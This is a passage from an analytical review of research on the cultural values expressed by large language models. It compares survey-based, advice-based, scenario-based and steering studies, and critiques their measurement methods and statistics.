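These numbers support the claim that the default is Western better than the claim that it persists under every framing. If a Western default held the answers back, Jordan should have been among the hardest countries to match, yet the label closed over 90% of the gap. The label made the match with Finland worse, but it still shifted the answers by at least 2.23, since they were 0.20 from Finland by default and 2.43 away when the model answered as a Finn. Some of this worsening is to be expected, because a country that close to the default has little to gain from any movement. That does not explain the result for Taiwan, which started 2.40 away.

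A poor result may also be due to the prompt. In *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026) found that Tao and colleagues' results also held for five models whose parameters anyone can download. They then searched for better instructions than "You are a citizen of X" using a program called DSPy, which tries different wordings and keeps those that bring the model's answers closest to the country's position on the map. In most settings, the resulting prompts did better than the handwritten one.

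So at least part of the remaining distance was not a fixed limit of the models. But the search selects prompts for closeness on a handful of survey questions, so the prompts it finds might change those answers without changing how the model writes an email or advises a user.

### Two studies with Hofstede's questionnaire

Luther and Brown published two studies in December 2025 that use Hofstede's 24 questions. In the study of eight models, each model answered the survey 50 times with no culture named and 50 times for each of six countries: China, France, India, Iran, Japan and the United States. Luther and Brown measured the distance between a model and a country by adding up the gaps between their scores on the six dimensions.

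When the prompt named no culture, five models were closest to the United States. DeepSeek-V3.1, from a Chinese company, was the closest, at a total distance of 52 points, or about 9 per dimension, followed by GPT-5 at 87. But GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 were closest to Iran, and Mistral Large was not close to any of the six countries in the study. With so few countries, the study cannot distinguish an American default from the Nordic one that Tao and colleagues' map suggests.

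These distances also depend on the constants that researchers choose for Hofstede's formulas. Luther and Brown chose constants to centre their calculated scores on 50, and different constants could change which country is nearest.

The two studies show how unstable such distances can be. DeepSeek-V3 is 97 points from the United States in one and 69 in the other, while DeepSeek-V3.1 is 52 points away in one and 76 in the other. The studies also differ in sample size and question wording, so the constants may not be the only reason. Whatever the cause, small differences in these rankings mean little.

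Cultural prompting reduced the total distance to the six countries for seven of the eight models. DeepSeek-V3.1's total fell from 1,037 to 792, or about 24%. The study reports 31%, which is the reduction divided by 792 instead of 1,037. Llama 3.1 moved further from the named country in five of six cases.

China and Japan were the furthest from the models before the prompt named a country. Naming the country reduced the distance by 17% for China and 19% for Japan, but no model got within 15 points per dimension of China. Japan's published masculinity score is very high, yet the models scored low on this dimension whether or not the prompt named Japan. On other questions, they seem to have overcorrected. When answering as Japanese respondents, they were surprisingly strict about company rules and rated free time as so unimportant that their indulgence score fell below Japan's real one.

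France is the best evidence for a persistent default. When the models were told to answer as a French person, their total distance from France rose from 1,310 to 1,489. Their distance from the United States fell from 1,028 to 909, nearly as low as the 892 they reached when told to answer as Americans. In the French role, all eight models were closer to the United States than to France, by 72 points on average. The models may be applying a general, mostly American idea of a Western democracy to France.

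The other study, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, addresses the objection that English prompts cause the Western lean. It tested six models, including two from DeepSeek. Both DeepSeek models gave answers closer to those of the United States than to those of China in all six combinations of language and cultural prompt, including when they answered in Chinese as a Chinese person.

These are the distances from China, added up over the six models:

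| Framing | Total distance from China |
|---|---|
| English, no country named | 1,350 |
| Chinese, no country named | 1,145 |
| Chinese, answering as Chinese | 1,059 |
| English, answering as Chinese | 948 |

Prompting in Chinese and naming China both brought the models closer to China, and naming China worked best in English. Yet even under the best framing for China, the models' distance from China was 948. This was greater than their distance of 868 from the United States under an unfavourable framing, in which they were prompted in Chinese with no country named.

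GPT-4.1 is a clear exception. When prompted in Chinese with no country named, it was 89 points from China, the study's only close match with that country. GPT-4, prompted in English, was also closer to China than to the United States, but not close to either. A Western default is common among these models but not universal, and at least one model moved away from it when only the language changed.

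The results for DeepSeek suggest that a developer's home country matters less than expected. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper divide in its audit, with Western models' outputs putting autonomy first and Chinese models' outputs favouring harmony. The findings are compatible, because a Chinese model's outputs could favour harmony more than an American model's and still produce a survey profile closer to that of the United States than to China's.

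### A pull towards the middle

In *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave Hofstede's questionnaire to five American and five Chinese models, which answered as average people from 20 countries in each of 20 languages. The simulated countries were much more alike than the real ones and sat near the middle of nearly every dimension. If the models had an American default, the simulated countries should have shifted towards the United States instead.

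This makes raw distance a misleading measure of skill. India had the smallest distance between simulated and published scores, but India is close to the average of the 20 countries, so a model can match it without knowing anything about India. Sukiennik and colleagues therefore divide the country's distance from the global average by the model's distance from the country:

deviation ratio = (country to global average) / (model to country)

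If a country is 20 points per dimension from the global average and the model is 10 points per dimension from the country, the ratio is 2. A program that gave the global average for every country would score exactly 1.

The United States scored 1.99, far ahead of Germany in second place with 1.13. Japan, India and Spain were just above 1. The other 15 countries were below it, from the Philippines at 0.98 to Bangladesh at 0.59. For those countries, the simple program would have come closer than the models did on average. (Hofstede's constants affect these ratios too, so it would be unwise to make much of 0.98 rather than 1.02.)

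Sukiennik and colleagues named a country in every prompt, so they did not measure a default. Their results suggest a different kind of Western advantage, in which the models describe most countries as moderate and similar, and only the United States distinctly. The Chinese models matched the United States better than the American models did, whether the prompts were in English or Chinese.

This is likely because models were trained on far more text about the United States. Countries with more web content in their main language had higher ratios, but the United States is so far ahead on both measures that it alone may account for most of this correlation.

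A model that portrays a Nigerian inaccurately may still be defaulting to Western values, or it may have learned inaccurate information about what Nigerians think. These two causes are hard to distinguish from its answers. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study in which models made the second kind of mistake, overestimating the moral concerns of people in Western nations and underestimating those of people elsewhere.

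### Advice on personal dilemmas

Users ask chatbots for advice more often than they ask them to fill in surveys. The 2026 audit *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, by independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten dilemmas. In one, an eldest child has a job offer abroad while ageing parents need support at home. In another, a husband expects his wife to give up her career after their marriage. Each dilemma ends with "What should I do?"

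The users came from ten countries, and the prompts had four versions:

- English, with no country stated
- the country's main language, with no country stated
- the country's main language, with a sentence such as "I am from India"
- English, with the same sentence

The plain English version served as the American baseline, and the other nine countries each had the remaining three versions. This gives (1 + 9 × 3) × 10 dilemmas × 3 models = 840 answers.

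Two LLM judges rated each answer from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist). Venkata averaged their ratings and subtracted an anchor, meaning a score from the World Values Survey that is supposed to represent local opinion on the same scale. The audit's worked example concerns the wife's career. If the advice to an Indian user scores 3.9 and the Indian anchor is 2.08, the misalignment is

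3.9 − 2.08 = +1.82,

so the advice is much more individualist than Indian opinion.

The average misalignment by this measure was +0.76, with +1.85 for Nigeria and +0.82 for India. Japan was the only country with a negative figure, −0.43, which Venkata attributes to an outdated stereotype of the Japanese as traditional and group-minded. Relative to the anchors, the models were most individualist about marriage and women's careers, but slightly more deferential when a user wanted to challenge a manager.

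### Separating the language from the country

The design is most useful for comparing the last two versions of the prompt. Both state the country and describe the same dilemma, and only the language differs. If an English answer with the country stated scores a, and switching to the local language adds b, the local-language answer scores a + b. Subtracting one from the other leaves b. (The difference b is the effect of language on a user who has already given their country, and it could be larger for someone who hasn't.)

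Prompting in the local language made Claude's advice less individualist by 0.144 points, but made Gemini's more individualist by 0.139 and GPT-5.4's by 0.094. If a prompt's language were enough to make advice reflect the associated culture, every model's advice should have become less individualist in most of these languages.

These effects are small and the evidence for each is weak. The p-values were 0.017 for Claude, 0.034 for Gemini and 0.097 for GPT-5.4. With three tests, a Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.05 / 3 ≈ 0.0167. Claude's p-value is just above that, and the other two are well above it. The evidence that Claude and Gemini differ is stronger than the evidence for either effect. If the two results are independent and roughly normal, the gap of 0.283 points between them is about three standard errors. But this comparison was chosen after seeing the data,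 and there were only ten dilemmas.

The label had a more noticeable effect. These are the average individualism scores for some of the countries, without any anchor:

| Country | Local language | Local language and country stated | English and country stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
| Nigeria | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| Germany | 4.10 | 4.15 | 4.40 |
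| Average of nine countries | 3.94 | 3.74 | 3.71 |

The American baseline was 4.23. Nigeria is a useful check because all its prompts were in English. Stating the country lowered Nigeria's score by 0.4 points, while the two columns with identical prompts differed by only 0.01.

### Checking the audit

The two judges' ratings agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.575. If their errors were independent, their average would have a reliability of about 0.73, which is good enough to detect large differences but poor for differences of 0.14 points. Any bias the judges share would not show up in the correlation. One judge was DeepSeek-V3, which Luther and Brown found to be among the models nearest the United States.

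The judges' instructions also included the user's country, which might have influenced their scores, but it made little difference in Nigeria's case. The Nigerian prompts that named no country were the same as the American baseline prompts. The judges were told that one set of answers was for Nigerians and the other for Americans, and their average scores were 4.17 and 4.23, respectively. The judges also apparently read the answers in whatever language the models wrote them. A judge that scores Hindi text differently from English text would create a language effect even if the advice were the same.

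The anchors have much more serious problems. The audit gives the number of the survey item behind each one, but the seventh-wave questionnaire of the World Values Survey has different questions under four of the five numbers:

| Item | Label in the audit | Question in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Q6 | Religion | How important religion is in one's life |
| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives than women |
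| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good or bad |
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities |

In the questionnaire, obedience as a quality to teach children is Q17, and whether divorce is justifiable is Q185.

The audit's anchors suggest that it used the wrong data, not just that it printed the wrong numbers. On "divorce", Germany scores 2.35 and India 2.39, which would make Germans slightly less accepting of divorce than Indians. That is hard to believe, but the same scores are quite possible for a question about respect for authority. On "gender roles", Germany scores lower than Russia and Brazil.

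The scaling is doubtful too. Venkata says that an anchor of 1 or 5 means that a country's average is at the end of the survey's answer scale. For a national average to be there, everyone in the sample would have to give the same extreme answer. Yet seven of the fifty country scores are exactly 1.00 or 5.00. Counts from the World Values Survey (2023) for China allow a direct check. On Q75, 847 people answered "a great deal", 1,927 "quite a lot", 228 "not very much" and 16 "none at all", for an average of 1.81 on a scale from 1 to 4. The audit's formula turns this into

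1 + 4 × (1.81 − 1) / (4 − 1) ≈ 2.07,

but the audit lists 1.59.

Even the worked example uses the wrong number for India, 2.08, which is the country's average over all five items. The anchor listed for the dilemma about the wife's career is 1.00, which would make the misalignment 3.9 − 1.00 = +2.90. If the item is about trust in universities, neither 2.08 nor 1.00 measures Indian views on working wives.

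The country gaps, the overall figure of +0.76 and the Japanese reversal are therefore unsupported. Japan's anchor is 5.00 for four of the ten dilemmas, and since 5 is also the highest possible score for advice, the misalignment on those four could not be positive. Without the anchors, the advice to Japanese users averaged 3.68, which is more individualist than the 3.04 for Indian users.

The comparison between conditions is still valid because both answers in each pair have the same anchor. If the anchor is k, then (a + b − k) − (a − k) = b, so k cancels out even if it is wrong.

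The unanchored scores still lean towards individualism. In the table above, only the Hindi prompts that name India average below the midpoint of 3. But the dilemmas may encourage this. The wife says "I do not want to give up my career", and a student forced into a degree feels "suffocated every day", so a model that simply takes the user's side will sound individualist. To separate this from a Western default, the audit would need matching dilemmas in which the user wants to do what the family expects and other people object. Even with the right items, survey averages may not be the right standard for advice.

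### Playing a native speaker and answering in the language

Several of these studies treat cultural prompting in English as a convenient substitute for a conversation in another language. Won and Hu tested this assumption in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (August 2026). They gave eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, 600 questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an English-language advice forum. In one condition, the model read and answered each question in one of twelve other languages, and the researchers translated the answer into English. In the other, the model read the question in English and answered in English as a native speaker of that language.

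One question was about a boyfriend who always responds to feedback with "I didn't mean to". When GPT-5.5 wrote in Korean, it suggested telling him that the feedback was meant to improve the relationship. When it wrote in English as a Korean speaker, it suggested telling him to take responsibility, or else "we're not solving anything".

The models also had to choose between three kinds of action:

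| | English | Native-speaker persona | Native language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confront the person or go to an authority | 34.1% | 32.3% | 28.8% |
| Withdraw or wait | 13.9% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| Redirect, for example by seeking a compromise | 52.0% | 53.4% | 57.6% |

The persona reduced confrontation only about a third as much as the language did. Its written advice used more friendly and positive words, but it was less concrete, addressed the other person's feelings less, and gave less help with planning what to do.

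Poor translation of the questions could have caused some of the difference, but the main pattern remained when Won and Hu kept only the questions that were translated most accurately. Changing the wording of the persona altered the size of the effects but not their general direction.

This does not necessarily contradict Rigouts Terryn and Bulté's finding that naming a culture worked better than changing the language. They measured how close the answers came to those of real respondents, whereas Won and Hu measured only how the two methods differ. Won and Hu's personas were also speakers of a language, not residents of a country.

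The persona's answers were close to the English ones, which fits the idea of a persistent default, but that default need not be Western. The twelve languages included German, Dutch and Swedish, and on concreteness and attention to feelings, the gap between the two methods was smaller for Japanese, Korean and Chinese than for several Germanic and Romance languages. If personas mainly suppressed non-Western ways of handling conflict, one would expect the opposite. Won and Hu had no advice from human speakers of these languages for comparison, so the Korean answer about the boyfriend may be no closer than the persona's to what a Korean friend would say.

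## The view that measured cultural differences are mostly noise or artefact

Both of the views above assume that a model has a stable cultural leaning, whether it follows the prompt's language or stays Western. Sceptics doubt this and think many measured differences are noise, where a model's answers change although nothing relevant to culture has changed, or artefacts, which are consistent but come from the test. For example, a model that tends to pick the first option will look religious if a question about the importance of religion lists "very important" first, and secular if it lists "not at all important" first. Averaging over many runs reduces noise, but removing an artefact requires changing the test.

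### Three assumptions behind the surveys

Khan and colleagues identify three assumptions in studies that give surveys to models. Stability means that a model's cultural leaning persists through harmless changes to the test. Extrapolability means that closeness to a culture on a few issues predicts closeness on others. Steerability means that a prompt can reliably make a model answer like people from a given culture. They tested each assumption on five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

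To test stability, they used 180 questions from international opinion surveys, with human answers from 15 countries. They gave models the answer options in one order and then in reverse, and asked for either an option's number or its full text. With all answers on a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation between countries was 0.114. Reversing the options or changing the reply format often moved a model's answers by more than that.

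This is a serious problem for any study that used only one order. But averaging the answers from both orders should largely cancel out a preference for early or late options, so the test does not rule out a stable leaning that remains afterwards. Khan and colleagues also did not measure how far the same changes would move people's answers. The figure of 0.114 describes differences between countries.

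In the test of extrapolability, the models answered Hofstede's questionnaire as typical people from 65 countries. When the countries were clustered on only one or two of Hofstede's six dimensions, the clusters matched those based on all six hardly better than chance. The same was true of the real countries' scores. A model's individualism score is therefore a poor basis for judging its whole culture, but this is because of how Hofstede's dimensions relate to each other, not because of a defect in the models.

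To test steerability, Khan and colleagues had the models answer the 180 questions as people from each of the 15 countries. They then divided the average distance between models and countries by the average distance between countries. A ratio above 1 means that another country's answers would usually be a better guess at a country's answers than the model's. The ratio was 6.14 with a handwritten prompt and 1.94 with program-optimised prompts.

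The first ratio looks too large to be right. If country averages have a standard deviation of 0.114 on a typical question, two countries will typically differ by about 0.114 × √2 ≈ 0.16. A ratio of 6.14 would then put the models about 0.99 away from the countries, which is almost the full length of the scale. Random answers would be only about 0.4 away, so there may be an error in the scaling. The second ratio implies a distance of about 0.31, which is plausible but still a poor match.

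### Hiring decisions and forced choices

Khan and colleagues also tested whether the instability was limited to direct questions about values. They had GPT-4o rewrite each of a set of cover letters for technology jobs in two opposite tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The five models then rated 100 pairs of letters for each of Hofstede's six dimensions.

The researchers varied four details of the task. The models rated the letters side by side or separately, used a scale of four, five or six points, played a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant, and either gave reasons or did not. Asking for reasons had the largest effects, 0.77 for long-term orientation and 0.49 for indulgence. The role had effects of about 0.3 to 0.4 on three of the six dimensions. The number of points on the scale never had an effect above 0.09, and all four details had little effect on power distance.

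Some of these changes are less trivial than they seem. The hiring manager worked for "an organization focused on improvement and progress", a focus the other two prompts didn't mention. Such a manager might sensibly prefer letters about long-term plans, and the role had its largest effect on long-term orientation. The rewriting could also have affected the letters' quality, since a letter with a short-term tone may be worse.

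The effect of giving reasons is harder to dismiss, but its cause is unclear. The models were told to give reasons before the rating, but the response template put the rating first. If the models followed the template, their reasons could not have influenced the ratings, and the request for reasons alone would have caused the shift.

A further experiment shows how a test can create an apparent preference. In 2025, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had GPT-4o make forced choices between two outcomes, and reported that it valued lives in some countries more than in others. Khan and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or another, for every pair of 11 countries. It chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale, but favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale without that option.

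The ranking may still be meaningful despite the neutral answers, because GPT-4o may have learned that "no preference" is the acceptable reply and still favour one option when that reply isn't available. Khan and colleagues asked about each pair in both orders, so a preference for the first option should mostly cancel out. But a forced choice can't distinguish a strong preference from a very weak one, and a reader who sees only the ranking would probably assume the preferences are strong.

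Khan and colleagues accept that the three assumptions may hold in particular cases, but they object that researchers seldom check them. They do not conclude that cultural evaluations are "fundamentally invalid".

### A noise-to-signal ratio

Nguyen and Ahmad proposed a way to check in August 2026. Using the same ten questions as Tao and colleagues, they calculated three standard deviations for each model and question:

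- σ_seed, the spread of ten answers to exactly the same prompt with different random seeds (numbers that determine the model's random choices)
- σ_prompt, the spread of answers across 30 versions of the instructions, in three tones and with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average person" and "a world citizen"
- σ_culture, the spread of the twelve models' average answers to the question

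The noise-to-signal ratio is then

NSR = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture.

Suppose a model rates how justifiable divorce is on a scale from 1 to 10. Its answers have a standard deviation of 0.6 across seeds and 0.9 across wordings, and different models' average ratings have a standard deviation of 2.0. The ratio is (0.6 + 0.9) / 2.0 = 0.75, so the noise is smaller than the differences between models. Nguyen and Ahmad treat a ratio above 1 as a failure.

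Three of the 120 model-question pairs had no ratio because of refusals. Of the other 117, 49 (42%) had a ratio above 1, including 14 above 2. The worst ratio was 5.56, for the Arabic model AceGPT-7B on abortion. Larger models were not necessarily steadier, since GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions and GPT-4o-mini failed on two.

Changing only the tone of the instructions could also move a model on the map. The friendly version invited the model to share its thoughts, and the combative one told it to be blunt. The largest shift, for Mistral-7B, was 2.41 map units, about the same as GPT-4o's average distance from all countries in Tao and colleagues' study (2.42). But Qwen2.5-3B moved by at most 0.11.

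### What the ratio measures

The denominator is the spread between models, which Nguyen and Ahmad call the "cultural signal". In the invented example, if the other eleven models gave more similar answers and the spread fell from 2.0 to 1.0, the first model's ratio would double to 1.5. It would then fail, although its own answers had not changed. If developers trained all their models to hold nearly the same opinions, fairly steady models could fail on every question.

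This affects the real results. GPT-4o's noise on the abortion question was 1.03 + 0.98 = 2.01, and the spread of the models' averages was 1.46, so the ratio of noise to spread was 1.38. On the question about homosexuality, which uses the same ten-point scale, the spread was 2.16. The same noise on that question would have given a ratio of 0.93, which would have passed.

A wide spread can also hide instability. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer about homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings, yet its ratio was only 0.57. (Its σ_seed was zero on every question because Anthropic offers no way to set a seed, so its ratios are probably too low.)

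The ratio is therefore suited to judging whether two models differ. The spread between countries would be a better denominator for judging whether a model is closer to Sweden or Jordan.

Adding the two kinds of noise is also deliberately strict. If they are independent, the usual total is √(σ_seed² + σ_prompt²), which is smaller. Using that formula would turn about a dozen of the 49 failures into passes but still leave nearly a third of the pairs above 1.

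The models still leaned Western. The average position of those that could be placed was only 0.39 units from the one Tao and colleagues reported for GPT models. On average, the friendly and combative tones moved the models further towards self-expressive and secular values. So the noise makes a single model's neighbours on the map unreliable, but it does not explain why the models lean the same way.

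Nguyen and Ahmad point out that the ratio tests only reliability, which is whether a measurement gives consistent results. A model could give the same answer about God every time without that answer meaning anything like what it would mean from a person.

### "Machine culture"

*Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, a January 2026 study by Yueqing Hu, Xinyang Peng and colleagues, suggests that models have their own regularities, which match no human culture and which the researchers call "machine culture". On this view, neither the developer's country nor the prompt's language predicts the answers in the way research on people would suggest.

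The study tested models of two origins in two languages. GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 did the text and picture-interpretation tasks, and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Baidu's iRAG-1.0 drew the pictures. The study ran each of its eight tasks 100 times for every combination of origin and language, for a total of 3,200 runs.

Four tasks concerned cognitive style. The image models drew a landscape, and LLM judges scored the drawings for extra objects and horizon height, because East Asians tend to add more objects and draw higher horizons. The other models described an underwater scene, explained why a colleague kept arriving late, and chose which two of three things belonged together.

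The other four tasks concerned emotion. Research on people suggests that Americans prefer excitement and East Asians prefer calm. The image models drew scenes of success and failure. The other models compared faces with bigger and smaller smiles, rated how often they would ideally have each of 39 feelings, and described their ideal state.

The study compares 18 measures with human findings. These are the results for prompt language, averaged over the two developers' models:

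| Task | Matches the human pattern | Contradicts it | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing a landscape | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Describing a scene | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explaining lateness | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Grouping things | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Drawing success and failure | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Judging smiles | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Rating ideal feelings | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Describing an ideal state | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 3 |

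Two of the 18 predictions are that Americans and East Asians will not differ. Without them, the effect of language matched the prediction on seven measures, contradicted it on six and was absent on three, so where language had an effect, its direction matched the prediction about as often as expected by chance. Differences by the developer's country were no more predictable, with seven matches, nine contradictions and two measures with no difference across all 18. For example, DALL-E 3 added 11.5 extra objects to its landscapes on average, while the Chinese model added 8.1.

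These results do not support the idea that language brings a culture with it, but most of the differences were too consistent across runs to be random. English prompts, for instance, produced higher ideal ratings for both excitement (4.52 against 4.12) and calm (4.93 against 4.72). In the table, the first counts as a match and the second as a contradiction, but both could come from a general tendency to give more emotional answers in English.

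Averaging the models also hides something. On the grouping task, the scores for pairing things by relationship were almost identical in Chinese and English, at 7.10 and 7.04. But the two models had moved in opposite directions:

| | Chinese prompt | English prompt |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | 5.30 | 6.78 |
| GPT-4o | 8.90 | 7.30 |

GPT-4o paired more by relationship in Chinese, as the language view predicts, and ERNIE did the reverse. The table above records no difference.

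The comparison of languages has two other problems. In the English story about lateness, the colleague is called "Z", while in the Chinese one the colleague has a Chinese name, Xiao Li, and is often late for meetings. The name is an implicit cue, so the study's best evidence for a language effect may not come from language alone. The researchers also instructed the judges in the language of the original prompt. If a judge counts objects differently when instructed in Chinese, the landscapes could seem to differ even if they did not. The researchers did not check the judges' scores against human ones.

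### Whether tuning flattened the emotions

When prompted in English to rate ideal feelings, ERNIE gave calm feelings the maximum score of 5 in all 100 runs. Hu and colleagues call this "service persona camouflage". They argue that tuning on human feedback has taught the models to act as relentlessly positive assistants, which hides whatever cultural differences they learned in pretraining.

This hypothesis is reasonable, but the study can't test it because every model in it had already been tuned. A proper test would give the questions to the same model before and after tuning, which is possible with some models whose parameters anyone can download. If the untuned version showed a difference between the languages and the tuned version did not, tuning probably removed it.

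ERNIE's score has simpler explanations. The task asks how often one would like to feel calm in an ideal world, and "all the time" is an unsurprising answer. The 100 runs also came from one model answering one questionnaire, so they lacked the differences between people that make human answers vary. The flattening was also incomplete, since ERNIE's average for calm was 4.83 in Chinese, and GPT-4o's ratings for excitement were well below the maximum, at 3.89 in Chinese and 4.11 in English.

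Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, make a broader version of the artefact argument. They gave questionnaires and behavioural tasks on personality and risk to 56 models and found that response bias influenced the answers more than any trait did. A model that agrees with nearly everything will look consistent and extreme if agreeing always indicates the same trait. If half of the items are reversed, so that agreeing with them indicates the opposite trait, the consistency disappears. Meyer and colleagues found that a questionnaire's apparent reliability depended almost entirely on how many of its items were worded so that bias and trait would push the answer in opposite directions. Consistent answers to a scale about groups or authority are therefore weak evidence of a cultural value unless some of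 the items are reversed.

### Steady rankings and unsteady scores

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence against the strongest sceptical view. The researchers gave twenty models scenarios with two acceptable courses of action, one for each end of an axis on the Inglehart-Welzel map, and scored each model by the share of its choices at one end. They varied the model's role and the topic, and for eleven models also the language (English or Russian) and the temperature.

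In *GYROval*, changing the wording of the test shifted scores by more than 20% of the scale, but the models kept roughly the same order. If the answers were mostly random, the order would change from one version to the next. The result therefore suggests that the models differ in ways that persist across wordings.

*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using psychological questionnaires. Differences between models were stable across repeated tests, but a model was harder to recognise across languages than within one.

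But a stable order is not enough for most claims about culture. If a new wording moves every model by 20% of the scale in the same direction, the most secular model is still the most secular, but the country closest to each model may have changed. These results make it safer to say that one model is more secular than another, but not that a model answers like a Finn.

### Scenarios and token probabilities

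One remedy is to ask models to make decisions instead of asking them about values. In *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) turned the question of how important religion is into a workplace dispute, in which a company considers replacing religious holidays with elective ones and the model supports or opposes the change. They had a language model write 600 such scenarios about families, workplaces and the law.

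They also avoided written answers. Before a model writes a word, it assigns a score to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Dang and colleagues took the scores z for the letters of the two options and calculated

P = e^(z₁) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂)),

where option 1 is the secular or self-expressive choice. If the model considers that letter three times as likely as the other, P is 0.75. A written answer would only show which option it chose.

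This removes noise from random word choice and gives a score even when a model would refuse or give a neutral answer. With direct questions, a detailed cultural prompt raised the refusal rate of a small Llama model from 10% to 30%, and 40% of a Qwen model's answers were a 5 or 6 out of 10. The scenarios moved all three models in the study further towards secular and self-expressive values, so the lean remained even without refusals.

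The scenarios may also be less sensitive to the wording of the instructions. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) across five versions of the instructions was 9.3% for a values questionnaire and 2.5% for decisions in scenarios.

However, many models are biased towards a particular letter, and this affects their token scores. Dang and colleagues assigned the options to A and B at random, which balances the bias across many scenarios but not within a single one. Companies also rarely reveal token probabilities for their commercial models, and Dang and colleagues tested only small open ones.

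A scenario may also not measure the same value as the direct question it replaces. Dang and colleagues asked 65 Vietnamese people to answer both. For six of the ten values, people's direct answers were significantly related to their scenario choices in at least one statistical test. For the other four, a model's choice about holidays or petitions may be weak evidence of the value on the map.

### Steering a model from the inside

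The same study tried to change the models' values without a prompt. While a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Dang and colleagues recorded these for each scenario with one option attached and then with the other, and averaged the differences. The result is a vector v that points from, say, traditional to secular. Adding a multiple of it to the activations,

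h′ = h + αv,

pushes the model in that direction, and a negative α pushes it back.

They found it hard to move a model along only one axis. For every unit of movement along the intended axis, it moved 0.72 to 0.81 units along the other. Combining the vector with a cultural prompt reduced this to 0.53 for Llama but helped the other two models less. The two axes also correlate across real countries, at 0.47, so the models may have learned a real pattern. A model's two coordinates are therefore not independent evidence, and a model that looks both secular and self-expressive may have one general tendency that shows up on both axes.

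Steering is evidence that the answers are not only noise, since random answers would not shift so systematically. But a direction that changes survey-like choices may not be one the model uses when it gives advice. Combining the vector with a prompt also lowered one model's score on a test of general knowledge from 61% to 53%.

### Measuring agreement as well as averages

Most of these studies compare a model with a country's average, although people within a country disagree. *Carefully Considering Culture* (Pothugunta and Lalor, 2026) used cultural consensus theory, which anthropologists developed to estimate a group's shared answers without an answer key.

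The method starts with the correlation between every pair of respondents. If the respondents share a culture, one main factor should account for much of their agreement. The share of variance this factor explains measures how strong the consensus is. Respondents who agree more with the others get a higher "competence" score, and the consensus answer to each question is an average weighted by these scores.

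Pothugunta and Lalor applied this to World Values Survey answers from ten countries. Ten models answered as people from each country, using six prompts each, which gave 60 simulated respondents. These are some results for the five less ethnically diverse countries (Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands):

| Topic | Consensus answers that match people's | Strength of models' consensus minus people's |
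|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 88% | +0.12 |
| Science and technology | 48% | +0.15 |
| Happiness and well-being | 36% | −0.31 |

On corruption, the models usually found the right consensus but agreed with one another too much. On science, they agreed too much on answers that were mostly wrong. On well-being, they agreed much less than people do. (That topic includes how often a family has gone without food or medicine, so it partly reflects living conditions rather than values.) Comparing averages could not have separated these failures.

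Some of the excess agreement probably comes from the prompts, most of which asked how "someone from" the country would answer. A well-informed person would give the typical answer every time, so 60 such people would agree far more than 60 ordinary residents answering for themselves. To measure whether models erase disagreement, the researchers would need to ask the model to answer as a range of people, or to estimate the percentage who would choose each option. The method shows the effect of wording, because each prompt counts as a separate respondent, but it does not control for the order of the options.

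### Questions that people chose themselves

A better test also needs better human data. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants filled in standard values questionnaires, then chose realistic situations they considered important and distinctive in their culture. For each situation, they ranked the values that mattered and wrote the response they thought was right. The dataset contains more than 6,000 situated questions.

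The researchers checked whether a person's questionnaire answers could predict which of two values that person would put first in a particular situation. The predictions were right about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because a language model matched the participants' own value labels to the questionnaire's categories, and its mistakes would weaken the measured relationship.

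Didenko and colleagues cite a benchmark in which models' questionnaire answers and their written reactions to situations had a median rank correlation of only 0.04. The models could still have real values, which complicates the sceptics' case. People have values, yet their abstract answers are also a poor guide to their priorities in a particular situation. In Yao and colleagues' data, participants put conformity above self-direction in questions about law and justice, but put self-direction well above conformity in questions about their own lives.

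Situated questions therefore give researchers a more relevant human standard, at least for these four countries. They don't make a model's answers more consistent, so studies that use them still have to vary the wording. They also make scoring harder. A Singaporean and a Chinese participant both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation, but one cared mainly about accuracy and the other about public order. A model that gave the same verdict would match both, whatever its reasons.

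### What a sound study should report

Researchers should ask every question with its options in each order, or at least rotate them so that each option appears in each position. For a question with two options, this only doubles the number of prompts. They should publish the results for each order as well as the average, so that readers can compare the effect of option order with the cultural difference. If a question forces a choice, they should also report how the model responds when it is allowed to decline.

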